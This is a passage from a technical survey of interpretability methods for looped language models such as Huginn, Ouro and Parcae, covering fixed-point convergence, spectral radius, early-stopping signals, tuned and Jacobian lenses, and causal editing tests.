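So $Y'$, the output of the first block, is also unchanged after one full pass through the loop. Repeating the argument with $B_2$, $B_3$ and so on gives a fixed point for every block. Input injection doesn't affect the proof, because the model injects the same encoded prompt each time. These fixed points usually differ, so the states repeat in a cycle.

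A lens applied to four different vectors will usually give four different readings, and in a settled loop those readings repeat at every iteration. A settled loop should therefore produce the swings that Lu and colleagues saw within Huginn's iterations. The swings aren't evidence that the model alternates between steps of a calculation, or that it has no hidden steps, since those could happen while the cycle is still forming. The repeating cycle is a further reason to compare readings of the same block across iterations, as in the rows of the table.

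The cycle also limits when the model can perform new steps. Blayney and colleagues show that the change in a block's attention weights from one iteration to the next is at most a constant times the change in its input states. Once those states stop changing, each block attends to the same earlier tokens in the same proportions on every iteration. The model then can't read one number from the question at iteration 20 and a different one at iteration 21, so any sequence of hidden steps must happen before the states settle.

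### Testing whether states have settled

Blayney and colleagues based their finding that Huginn settles while the smaller Ouro drifts on runs of four models for 128 iterations, using 256 GSM8K questions with worked solutions. They treated the last iteration as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it:

$$\lVert h_{l,r} - h_{l,128} \rVert_2$$

Here $h_{l,r}$ is the state after block $l$ in iteration $r$. The distance to the last state fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama. Every curve must reach zero at iteration 128, where the last state is compared with itself, so the relevant measure is how early a curve gets close to zero and stays there.

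Measuring step size instead can be misleading. Ouro's steps also shrink to a low level, although the model doesn't reach a fixed point. Even steps that shrink toward zero don't guarantee convergence. For example, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

Cosine similarity can also mislead because it compares only the directions of two vectors. In some of the randomly initialised models without input injection, the state grew so large that each block's update barely changed its direction. The state looked settled by this measure even though its length kept increasing.

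Ouro's drift matters less for ordinary use because its final training used only four iterations. Its attention patterns repeat closely from one iteration to the next over the first eight iterations, and change substantially only further outside the training range.

A few tokens in Huginn follow the orbits that Geiping and colleagues plotted, or keep sliding in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in about 0.02% of GSM8K tokens without a system prompt, and in 0.14% with the long system prompt from the original orbit plots. They chose the detection thresholds by eye, so these figures are rough, but other thresholds also gave low rates. A reading of one Huginn block that keeps oscillating across iterations is unusual and worth repeating with different starting noise.

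### Input injection and the spectral radius

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, the paper that introduced the model, write one iteration as the sum of three parts:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(h_t, e)$$

The matrix $A$ sets how much of the old state carries over, $B$ feeds in the encoded prompt $e$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the nonlinear contribution of the blocks. Without $\mathcal{R}$, the state converges from any starting point if the *spectral radius* of $A$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

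For example, if the state is a single number and each iteration halves it and adds 3, a state starting at 0 goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and approaches 6. A state starting at 100 goes to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and also approaches 6. The carry-over of 0.5 gradually removes the effect of the starting value, and the injected 3 determines where the state ends up. With a carry-over of 1, a state starting at 0 goes to 3, 6, 9 and never settles. With a carry-over of 0.5 and no injection, the state approaches 0 from any starting value.

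Injection lets a loop's state become independent of its random start while still depending on the prompt. Ouro is what Olszowiec and colleagues call a "carry loop", whose starting state is the embedded prompt. In the linear case, if such a loop converges to the same point from every starting state, that point can't depend on the prompt. This may partly explain why Ouro drifts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because random models with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps were unstable even with injection.

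Prairie and colleagues found that the learned spectral radius was 1 or more in training runs that diverged and below 1 in those that converged. Parcae keeps the radius below 1 by making $A$ a diagonal matrix whose entries always lie between 0 and 1. Blayney and colleagues measured radii of 0.45 to 0.52 in the trained retrofitted models. They also report 0.24 for Huginn, but caution that the linear analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the running sum.

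To isolate the effect, they trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number, $\rho$, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, replaced $A$. Training used eight iterations on average and never more than 16. They then ran the models for up to 128 iterations. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, next-token predictions got worse beyond the training range, and attention patterns drifted. With $\rho = 0.25$, all three stayed steady.

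A radius below 1 still doesn't guarantee that a real loop settles, because the nonlinear part can keep a state circulating indefinitely. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) tested very small Parcae-like models with random weights and carry-overs from 0.3 to 0.95. The states always stayed within bounds, but at each setting, the states of one or two of the ten models were still changing after 20,000 iterations.

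Near a fixed point, the spectral radius of the whole loop's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one) determines whether small disturbances die out. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that penalises this spectral radius directly. For an existing model, it is simpler to record the states and check whether they stop changing.

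### Right answers that disappear as the loop settles

The state a model settles into may not give the best answer. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to the end, across a gap of up to six padding tokens. Each position could attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol could move only one place per iteration. Training always used eight iterations.

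The model copied the symbol perfectly at that depth, but it answered correctly only within a few iterations of it. The answer was gone by the time the loop reached its fixed point, even though the fixed point was more stable than before training. Applying a lens only at the fixed point would make it seem that the model couldn't do the task.

This model also works in steps, since the symbol has to pass through every position in between. Evidence that a loop settles therefore does not rule out hidden steps before it settles.

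Training at random depths makes the answer less likely to disappear. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) compared two small models trained on simple children's stories. The model always trained with four iterations had a loss of 1.97 at four iterations, which rose to 2.50 at sixteen. The model trained at random depths had a loss of 1.89 at four iterations and 1.88 at sixteen. Huginn was also trained at random depths, which is a reason to trust its late readings more than those of a model trained at one depth.

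### Scores that move while the answer stays the same

The decoded answer can stay the same while the state and the scores change. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) reports that, in a model that runs its loop four times, the top token was the same after every pass at 95.6% of positions, although the probabilities often changed.

Luo and Yu worked out which score changes can affect the winner. Take four answer options with the following invented log-probabilities at an intermediate iteration, and two possible sets of final scores:

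| Option | Intermediate | Final, shared shift | Final, uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −2.6 | −3.6 | −3.8 |
| C | −3.1 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| D | −4.0 | −5.0 | −4.1 |

With the shared shift, all four options' scores fall by 1. The probability of A drops from 13.5% to 5.0%, but the order of the options doesn't change, and A still has 49.6% of the probability that goes to the four. The model has only moved probability from these options to other tokens, though on a plot the drop would look like a loss of confidence.

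A cautious test would call A safe only if its lead over B is more than twice the largest change in any score, because A could fall and B could rise by that amount. Under the shared shift of 1, A fails this test because its lead of 0.6 is less than 2, even though a shared shift can never change the order.

Luo and Yu tighten the test in three stages. The first stage removes the shared shift by comparing A's lead with the spread between the largest and smallest changes. The spread is 0 for the shared shift, so A passes. In the uneven change, B falls by 1.2 and D by 0.1, so the spread is 1.1 and A fails.

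The second stage compares the largest gain any rival made on A with A's lead over B. D gained 0.9 and A's lead was 0.6, so A still fails. The third stage compares each rival's gain with that rival's own starting gap. D gained 0.9 but started 2.0 behind, and B and C lost ground, so A passes. A passes this stage if and only if it is the sole winner at the end.

They applied the tests to 32 questions each from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, scoring the full text of every option. Huginn ran for 32 iterations and the smaller Ouro for four, with checks a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. After the shared shift was removed, the remaining two stages made answers pass earlier, on average by 22.5% to 34.4% of the run. That is about 7 to 10 iterations in Huginn and a little over one in Ouro. Much of the change in the scores was therefore in directions that couldn't affect which option scored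 highest.

These tests need the final scores, so they can explain a completed curve but can't be used to decide when a model should stop. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a related condition for skipping iterations. The top token will be the same as in the full model if its lead is large enough relative to the limit on the error in the predicted state and the output head's sensitivity to such errors.

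### When the top answer changes late

Some score changes replace the leading answer. Luo and Yu tested whether this happens more often than the size of the changes would suggest by reassigning each set of changes among the four options in all 24 possible orders. On 128 MMLU questions, Huginn's intermediate answer was also its final answer 78% of the time, compared with 82% under the reassigned changes. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 70% and 77%. Huginn's later iterations therefore replace the leading answer slightly more often than randomly assigned changes of the same size would. Ouro showed no clear difference.

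When the leading answer changes between iterations, the change doesn't necessarily correct a mistake. The next table compares Huginn's answers to the same 128 MMLU questions at four earlier iterations with its answers at iteration 32. For this comparison, Luo and Yu scored the option letters.

| Earlier iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
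| 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |

The changes after iteration 4 raised accuracy by 13 percentage points overall, but nearly half of them replaced one wrong answer with another. After iteration 16, Huginn corrected four wrong answers and changed six correct ones to wrong ones, too few changes to show a trend. Von Busch's addition example, where the late change was a correction, may therefore not be typical of late changes. Huginn's answers may also change differently on multiple-choice questions than on sums, and it got only 34% of the multiple-choice questions right.

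When the top token for a single prompt changes at a late iteration, a sensible first check is how close the two tokens' scores were beforehand. If the gap was tiny, a small drift in the scores could reverse the order without any new step in the calculation. A large gap means the model's prediction changed more, but the lens still can't show why.

### Tokens that settle at different times

Averages can completely hide late changes. Logan trained a larger model on educational web text, with eight iterations on average, and tracked its predictions for individual tokens. Logan counted a token's prediction as still changing if the KL divergence between its latest two output distributions was above 0.001 nats.

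| Iteration | Tokens still moving | Mean KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% | 0.032 |
| 6 | 72.7% | 0.0037 |
| 7 | 33.0% | 0.0014 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.00054 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.0000085 |

Logan places the median token's convergence at about iteration 6, but by this threshold the median token converges between iterations 6 and 7. At iteration 8, the mean is below the threshold, but one token in ten still has not converged.

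Settling time also depends on the type of token. In this model, spaces settled fastest on average, followed closely by numerals, and words took longest. In the smaller model trained on stories, numerals took longest. Logan suggests that the stories contain simple arithmetic that benefits from extra iterations, whereas numbers in web text are often isolated and hard to predict however long the loop runs. Curves from ordinary prose are therefore a poor guide to when the digits of a sum will settle.

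These differences are large enough to save computation. In one model, Logan stopped updating each token once its successive decoded predictions were nearly identical, and matched the quality of eight iterations with an average of 4.94. A trained linear router, which used the current state to predict whether the top token would change later, needed an average of 7.99 to do the same.

### Simple stopping signals and learned gates

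*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) makes a similar comparison with learned exit gates like Ouro's. The researchers trained small models with up to six iterations on nested arithmetic modulo 23. Some models had a gate that learned when to stop. The others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on the loss at each iteration. The researchers stopped the loop in these models when the top token's lead over the runner-up passed a threshold.

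When training gave more weight to early iterations, the simple rule reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.4 iterations. A linear gate needed 2.8 and a more complex gate 3.6. The simple rule reached 99% accuracy in under 1.6 iterations, while neither gate reached 98% at any depth.

The difference came mostly from the states the models had learned to produce. The gates, like Ouro's, also weight the training losses, so they affect the predictions they later select from. To separate these two roles, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on the models trained with fixed loss weights but brought no improvement on those trained with a gate.

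The same experiments show that a state can keep moving after its answer is ready. In one of the fixed-weight models, stopping based on the top token's lead gave 100% accuracy after an average of 1.26 iterations. Waiting for the state to stop moving took 5.80 iterations and gave 99.5%. On a curve of state movement, the model would appear to be still working on the problem long after it could give the right answer.

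The results were closer on Ouro. Popescu and colleagues compared its exit gate with the best simple rule for each of six benchmarks and both model sizes, choosing the rules on separate validation questions. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. Most of the accuracy differences were under one percentage point. The gate is therefore a useful second signal of when a prediction is ready, but there is little reason to prefer it to the decoded predictions for deciding when to stop.

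## Fitting a linear map before decoding: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both apply a linear map before decoding, to undo format changes like the one in the rotation example. They obtain the map differently, which matters most for intermediate results such as the 6 in 2 * 3 + 1.

### A map trained to match the final prediction

Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens by making two changes to the logit lens. The logit lens treats the sum of all later updates as zero, so they replaced that zero with a learned constant $b_\ell$ for each layer. They then added a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to convert the layer's format into that of the final layer:

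$$q_\ell(s) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(A_\ell s + b_\ell)\,W\big)$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the decoded one:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell(s))\big]$$

Each map starts as the identity, so before training the method is the same as the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took less than an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

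The tuned lens was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens, and it gave sensible predictions from layers of GPT-Neo and BLOOM where the logit lens had failed. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, though less well when the statistics of their states differed more. A map may therefore also transfer between the late iterations of a looped model, which produce very similar states.

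Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relied on the same features as the model. They searched layer 18 of Pythia-410M for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's own state. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens therefore relied on directions that mattered to the model, but this doesn't show that the model had already computed the answer from them at that layer.

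#### Finding the answer too early

The training loss rewards a map for matching the model's final distribution, not for showing intermediate results. An unrestricted map would minimize the loss by giving, for each state, the average of the model's final distributions over every text that leads to that state. A linear map can only approximate this average, but it still lowers its loss by predicting the effect of the later blocks. If a state encoded the 6 and the 1 as distances along two directions, a linear map could add them, and the lens might show 7 before any block of the model had computed it.

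Belrose and colleagues argue that training the map to match the model's own predictions, rather than correct answers, doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. This avoids one problem with probes trained on labels. The map can still show the model's answer too early, because its training target is the prediction after all the layers have run.

Maps trained on looped models show how large the effect can be. To save computation, *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* fitted linear maps with offsets that predict a late state from the state after the first iteration. On a four-option version of GSM8K, the looped model LoopRes scored 23.6% after one iteration, which is about chance. Decoding the predicted final state raised this to 42.4%, although the model reached only 33.3% after all three iterations. The maps did better partly because, unlike a tuned lens,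 they were also trained on correct answers. Treating the 42.4% as a reading of the first state would suggest that the model had solved problems after one iteration that it often still got wrong after three.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fitted tuned lenses to looped models, using the same loss and training length as Belrose and colleagues. Their main looped model runs ten prelude blocks once, eight core blocks twice and ten coda blocks once. They used the lenses to follow predictions on prompts containing worked examples. They warn that the readings don't show which layers causally compute a prediction. With only two iterations, there is also little room to trace how a value changes across the loop.

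### A map computed from the model

The Jacobian lens needs no training objective. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. Their map is an average of derivatives:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial s_{\text{target},\,t'}}{\partial s_{v,\,t}}\right], \qquad q_v(s) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(J_v s)\,W\big)$$

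Each derivative is a Jacobian matrix, with one entry for every pair of numbers in the two states. The target is normally a state near the end of the model. The average covers 1,000 prompts, the positions $t$ in each prompt, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. If $J_v$ is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens.

A single prompt's Jacobian would mix the model's general tendency to express a concept with how that prompt uses it. Averaging over prompts is supposed to leave the general tendency. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, maps averaged over as few as ten prompts recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did.

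Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of a word in that sentence, the lens's top tokens changed with depth from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers to the rest of the word being copied. This is the ordered trace that Lu and colleagues looked for in Huginn, but in a model without a loop. The logit lens also decoded "nine" and "seven" but missed "arithmetic" and "math".

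On another prompt, the Jacobian lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" appeared in its ranking at some layers, but below the predicted answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on every set, and the tuned lens did worst overall. When they instead measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was further from the final distribution than the logit lens through most of the network. In practice too, then, a lens's agreement with the output is a poor guide to how well it recovers intermediate concepts.

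In roughly the first third of Sonnet's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's predictive advantage over the logit lens came from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the state.

### What the two objectives reward

Suppose the state at the last token contains a copy of the number 6, but the later blocks don't use the copy and instead read the 6 from an earlier position. A tuned lens can still use the copy because it helps predict the answer. The derivative with respect to the copy is zero, though, because changing the copy would not affect the later blocks. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational and contrast it with the causal objective of their own lens.

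The two kinds of objective sometimes lead to the same map. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the later state as a function of the state being read. They show that if the state being read follows a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares linear fit. For example, later blocks might turn a single number $x$ into $x^3$. If $x$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, the derivative $3x^2$ averages 3, and the least-squares slope is also 3. If $x$ is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1.

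Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the states of real transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error and found that, on Qwen3-8B, it grew with the distance between the source and target layers. Even where the Gaussian result holds, it describes a least-squares fit to later states, whereas the tuned lens is fitted to the next-token distribution, so its training still favours the next token over other concepts.

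Ostrow and colleagues explain the Jacobian lens by what survives averaging. For a direction $u$ of length 1 in the state, they write the strength of the averaged response as a product:

$$\lVert J u \rVert = a(u)\,\rho_\tau(u)\,\rho_c(u)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a small change along $u$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). A direction can have a large effect in every prompt and still be missing from the lens if those effects point different ways.

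This averaging could hide arithmetic from the Jacobian lens. A model might store a digit as an angle on a circle and add $b$ by rotating the state through $b$ tenths of a full turn. The Jacobian for each $b$ is that rotation, which loses no information, but the rotations cancel when averaged over the ten possible values of $b$, so $J$ is zero. Huginn may not add numbers this way, but a Jacobian-lens reading without a 6 would be only weak evidence that the model never computed a 6.

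### Fitting the lens through a loop

Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to the larger Ouro model, to Huginn and to the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B. They used the same 1,000 WikiText prompts of 128 tokens for all three models and left out the first 16 positions of each prompt. They fitted a separate map for each virtual layer, so a block that runs 16 times has 16 maps.

Wang and Reid first fitted lenses that targeted the end of the whole computation, as one would for an ordinary transformer. With these lenses, Ouro's first three iterations decoded to punctuation. They traced the problem to the linear map and fitted further lenses that targeted the end of each iteration. With the new lenses, meaningful words appeared from the second iteration onwards.

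Averaged Jacobians get smaller with distance from the target in all three models, because the Jacobians of individual prompts are similar near the target but differ more across tens of blocks. More than one iteration from its target, Ouro's average map had 13% to 30% of the overall size of an identity matrix. A small average map can still carry a concept that the individual Jacobians map similarly, so Wang and Reid tested for particular concepts as well as measuring the whole vector.

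#### Italy at Ouro's loop boundary

Wang and Reid tested a prompt whose answer is the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Italy", but identifying Italy is the natural intermediate step. They chose pairs of layers where separate checks indicated that both states represented Italy. They then applied the averaged Jacobian to the earlier state and tested whether they could still decode Italy from the result.

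| Route | Blocks crossed | Cosine similarity of states | Italy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of an iteration to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of iteration 2 to middle of iteration 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary preserves the state better than the map through Qwen does, as measured by cosine similarity. But in the mapped state, the Italy direction had only about a tenth of its strength in the actual later state, which is no better than the result for unrelated concepts.

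Wang and Reid argue that the concept of Italy disappears because Ouro turns its state into a next-token prediction at the end of the iteration, so the next iteration has to compute it again. Looping alone can't be the cause, because concepts stay readable throughout Huginn's loop.

The evidence for this explanation comes from only one concept in one prompt. The routes across Ouro's boundary are also longer than those within an iteration, so the comparison at a similar distance relies on a different model. The result applies only to averaged Jacobians. Italy might cross the boundary in a form that depends on the prompt, and averaging would then erase it even though it was still present in the model.

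A linear map fitted to the states themselves can carry useful information between iterations, at least in another model. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* used such a map to predict the second state of the three-iteration model ARLoop from its first, without using correct answers. When the last iteration ran from the predicted state, the model chose the right next token in 56 of 144 cases, compared with 36 when it ran from a copy of the first state and 60 when all three iterations ran normally. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of map on Ouro with the Italy prompt, which would be a useful test of Wang and Reid's account.

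Further evidence suggests that Ouro's iterations are unusually self-contained. For any one prompt, the Jacobian of a long route is the product of the Jacobians of its two halves, but this need not hold for Jacobians averaged over prompts. If both halves have a derivative of 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, the whole route averages 1, but each half averages 0. In Ouro, when the halves met at the end of an iteration, the product of their averages had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 with the average for the whole route. In Huginn, the similarity was 0.25 to 0.84. A researcher can therefore fit Ouro's lenses one iteration at a time and multiply them, but has to fit Huginn's over the whole route.

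#### What Ouro's own lenses show

When the lenses target the end of each iteration, the middle layers decode the boot riddle to "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first iteration. In the second they decode to "Italy", which stays readable in the third and fourth.

A second version of the riddle asked what currency the country used before 2002. Here Wang and Reid approximated each state by a weighted sum of up to 25 token directions and counted the layers and positions where a token had substantial weight. In Ouro, which correctly answered "the Italian lira", the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loop. The count for "euro" peaked at 259 in the second iteration, then fell to 188. Huginn answered that the currency was the euro, and words for Italy or the lira appeared only five times across all its virtual layers.

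This looks more like a hidden step than anything the logit lens showed in Huginn's sums. But this is only one riddle, and Ouro's answer contains the word "Italian", so some of the rise in "Italy" could come from the model preparing to output that word.

The Jacobian lens also gives sharper readings than direct decoding. In the unnamed-sport prompt, the logit lens gave "Football" only 3% at one Ouro state, while the Jacobian lens gave "football" 50% and "soccer" 21% at the same state. Ouro settled on rugby later in its reply, so the higher probabilities don't mean it had already chosen a sport.

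### Tokyo across Huginn's iterations

In Huginn, a lens works only on states from the one or two iterations before its target. Wang and Reid asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, ran the model for 16 iterations, and read that single run through four lenses with different targets:

| Target of the lens | Iterations where "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| End of iteration 4 | 2–3 |
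| End of iteration 8 | 7 |
| End of iteration 12 | 10–11 |
| End of the coda | 14–15 |

The lens aimed at the coda, used alone, suggests that Huginn works out the answer near the end of its run, but "Tokyo" is readable with the other lenses more than ten iterations earlier. However, "Tokyo" is the final answer, and the intermediate step to look for is "Japan". An averaged Jacobian might even produce an early "Tokyo" from a state that so far represents only Japan, if a small push towards "Japan" makes the model more likely to say "Tokyo" across many texts.

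Readings appeared later for harder questions. When the question was about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, "French" was readable by the third iteration. The boot riddle gave only weak, late readings, which is consistent with Huginn's failure to answer it.

Huginn seems to keep recomputing its answer from the prompt, rather than storing "Tokyo" in its state from iteration 3 onwards. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing the encoded prompt, which enters the core at every iteration, with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. In some runs they made the swap as late as iteration 12. In all 30 runs, the final output became the answer to the new prompt. The old answer faded from the readings within about two iterations, and the new one came close to first place within about four. A reading that stays the same for twelve iterations therefore needn't be a stored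 result.

#### One fit for every iteration

Fitting a separate lens for every iteration would take a lot of compute, but Huginn's maps repeat across iterations. Wang and Reid compared the lenses aimed at iterations 8 and 12, matching each virtual layer with the one at the same distance from its own target. The matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when one set was shifted by a single iteration. Wang and Reid conclude that the core applies the same average map at every iteration, so a lens fitted at one iteration will work for all of them.

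Shared weights don't guarantee this near-perfect match, because a derivative also depends on the state at which it is taken. For example, the derivative of $x^3$ is 3 at $x = 1$ and 12 at $x = 2$. The match probably also reflects how little Huginn's average state changes from iteration to iteration by that point. Ouro's maps fit this explanation, with an average similarity of 0.885 across iterations that rises to 0.988 between the last two, where its predictions also change least. Reusing a lens therefore seems safe in Huginn's later iterations. In the first few, where a short calculation might happen, it would be safer to fit a separate lens and check whether it matches the reused one.

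### When the curve describes the lens

Because Huginn's lenses work only over short distances, the spacing of their targets can by itself produce a trend in the readings. With targets at the ends of iterations 4, 8 and 12, a state from iteration 5 is three iterations from its target and mostly unreadable, while a state from iteration 7 is one iteration away. A plot that combines these readings mixes changes in the state with changes in its distance to the target.

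Wang and Reid ran into this with a question about what the largest land animal eats. They counted how often relevant words appeared among the lens's top eight tokens. With only the four original lenses, they found 638 appearances. The count rose with depth, and 32 of the virtual layers had none, so it looked as though Huginn was gradually accumulating concepts. They then fitted twelve more lenses, so that every iteration had a target at its end. The total rose to 1,622, no layer was empty, and the upward trend disappeared. The first iteration had 21 appearances, those in the middle of the run had 86 to 108 each, and only the coda stood out, with 343.

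Counts still rose within each iteration as the states got closer to the target. Comparing states at equal distances from their targets corrects for this.

#### Content with no average effect

Adding targets can't help the lens read content that doesn't influence them. If changing part of a state has no effect on the later state, the derivative with respect to that part is zero and the lens discards it. Wang and Reid describe this as blindness to anything that isn't affecting the next token. They think it explains why an experiment failed in which they named a category and asked the models to bring a member of it to mind. In all three models, the intended concept was no more readable than unrelated ones, and asking the models to think of it didn't make it more readable.

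Their description is slightly too strong. The map is averaged over other texts and fixed before the researcher reads a new prompt, so it picks up directions that usually affect later states. The lens can therefore show content that the model isn't using in the current sentence. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. Wang and Reid got a similar result when they told Ouro to focus on a topic while writing something else. The topic reached the lens's top five 77% of the time, compared with 39% under a control instruction. The lens may also miss content that the model is using, if the effect of that content varies too much between contexts to show up in the average.

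The lens leaves out much of each state. Even 50 token directions together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in Huginn's states and 22% in Ouro's. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the averaging can explain arbitrarily little of that variation, so these low shares don't make the readings wrong, but it is risky to assume that a state lacks information because the corresponding word is missing from the reading. When Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of words, the lens's rankings recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn. Approximating the same states as sums of token directions recovered 4.9 and 3.6.

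## Testing whether the model uses what a lens reads

If a lens decodes "Italy" from a state, the state contains something that correlates with Italy, but the blocks that run afterwards may not use it. In Merin's test on capitals, described earlier, a probe could identify the country from the last token's state, but replacing that whole state left the answer unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe uses have little effect on the model's behaviour. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the output far more than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

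Even the Jacobian lens can show content that the model isn't using on a particular prompt. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the state partway through the computation, let the model finish, and look at the answer.

### Replacing, swapping and removing

The broadest edit replaces a whole state. The researcher runs a second prompt, the donor, and copies its state at a chosen virtual layer and token into the run on the first prompt. If the model then gives the donor's answer, something in that state affects the answer, but the test doesn't identify what. *Beyond the Training Horizon* also copies states between iterations of the same run.

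A narrower edit swaps one concept for another. If $a$ and $b$ are directions of length 1 for the two concepts, a simple version takes the state's component along $a$ and moves it to $b$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot a)\,a + (h \cdot a)\,b$$

Removal leaves out the last term. For a direction $d$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If the state is $h = (5, 0)$ and the direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$. The state's component along $d$ is therefore $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$, and subtracting it from $h$ gives $(3.2, -2.4)$. The dot product of this vector with $d$ is $1.92 - 1.92 = 0$, so it has no component along $d$. The subtraction doesn't change the part of $h$ at right angles to $d$.

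Wang and Reid took their directions from the Jacobian lenses they had fitted. Barez and colleagues consider this use an advantage of the Jacobian lens, since researchers have mostly used the logit lens and the tuned lens for decoding.

### Controls for an edit

Any large enough change to a state can spoil an answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether language models use properties such as grammatical information by removing them, so it also removed random directions for comparison. If the random removal did as much harm, the test gave no evidence that the model used the property. A swap is a stricter test, because the model has to give the specific answer that the new concept implies.

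Replacing the whole state at a token tests whether that state affects the output at all. If it doesn't, the failure of a narrower edit there is not evidence about whether the model uses the particular concept.

In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used several controls together. Their test model follows a chain of ten memorised facts from one entity to the next over six iterations. At one token, they replaced only the part of the state that a probe used to identify the current entity, using the corresponding part of a state in which the model had reached a different entity. The model then gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the iteration.

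The highest figure came from the first iteration. But in that iteration, replacing a random part of the state, matched in size, also produced the donor's answer 51% of the time, so much of the effect wasn't specific to the entity. In iterations 2 to 5, the random edit produced the donor's answer less often than the real edit did, by 67 to 82 percentage points. Massoli and colleagues also used donors that had reached the same entity by a different route. The model then kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, which makes it unlikely that the edit worked by damaging the state or by carrying over something else from the donor.

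### Swapping a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid used questions whose answers depend on an intermediate concept. For instance, swapping Japan for France partway through the model's processing of a question about a capital should change the answer from Tokyo to Paris. They ran 192 trials, 48 each for countries, months, animals and numbers. They applied each swap at every token and throughout the middle layers, where their lenses gave the clearest readings.

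On Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer, 42% of the swaps produced the implied answer. The larger Ouro model came close to this, but only when the edit covered every iteration from the second onwards:

| Iterations edited in Ouro | Success | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| 3 only | 29% | about 30 of 48 | not given | not given |
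| 4 only | 25% | 30 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
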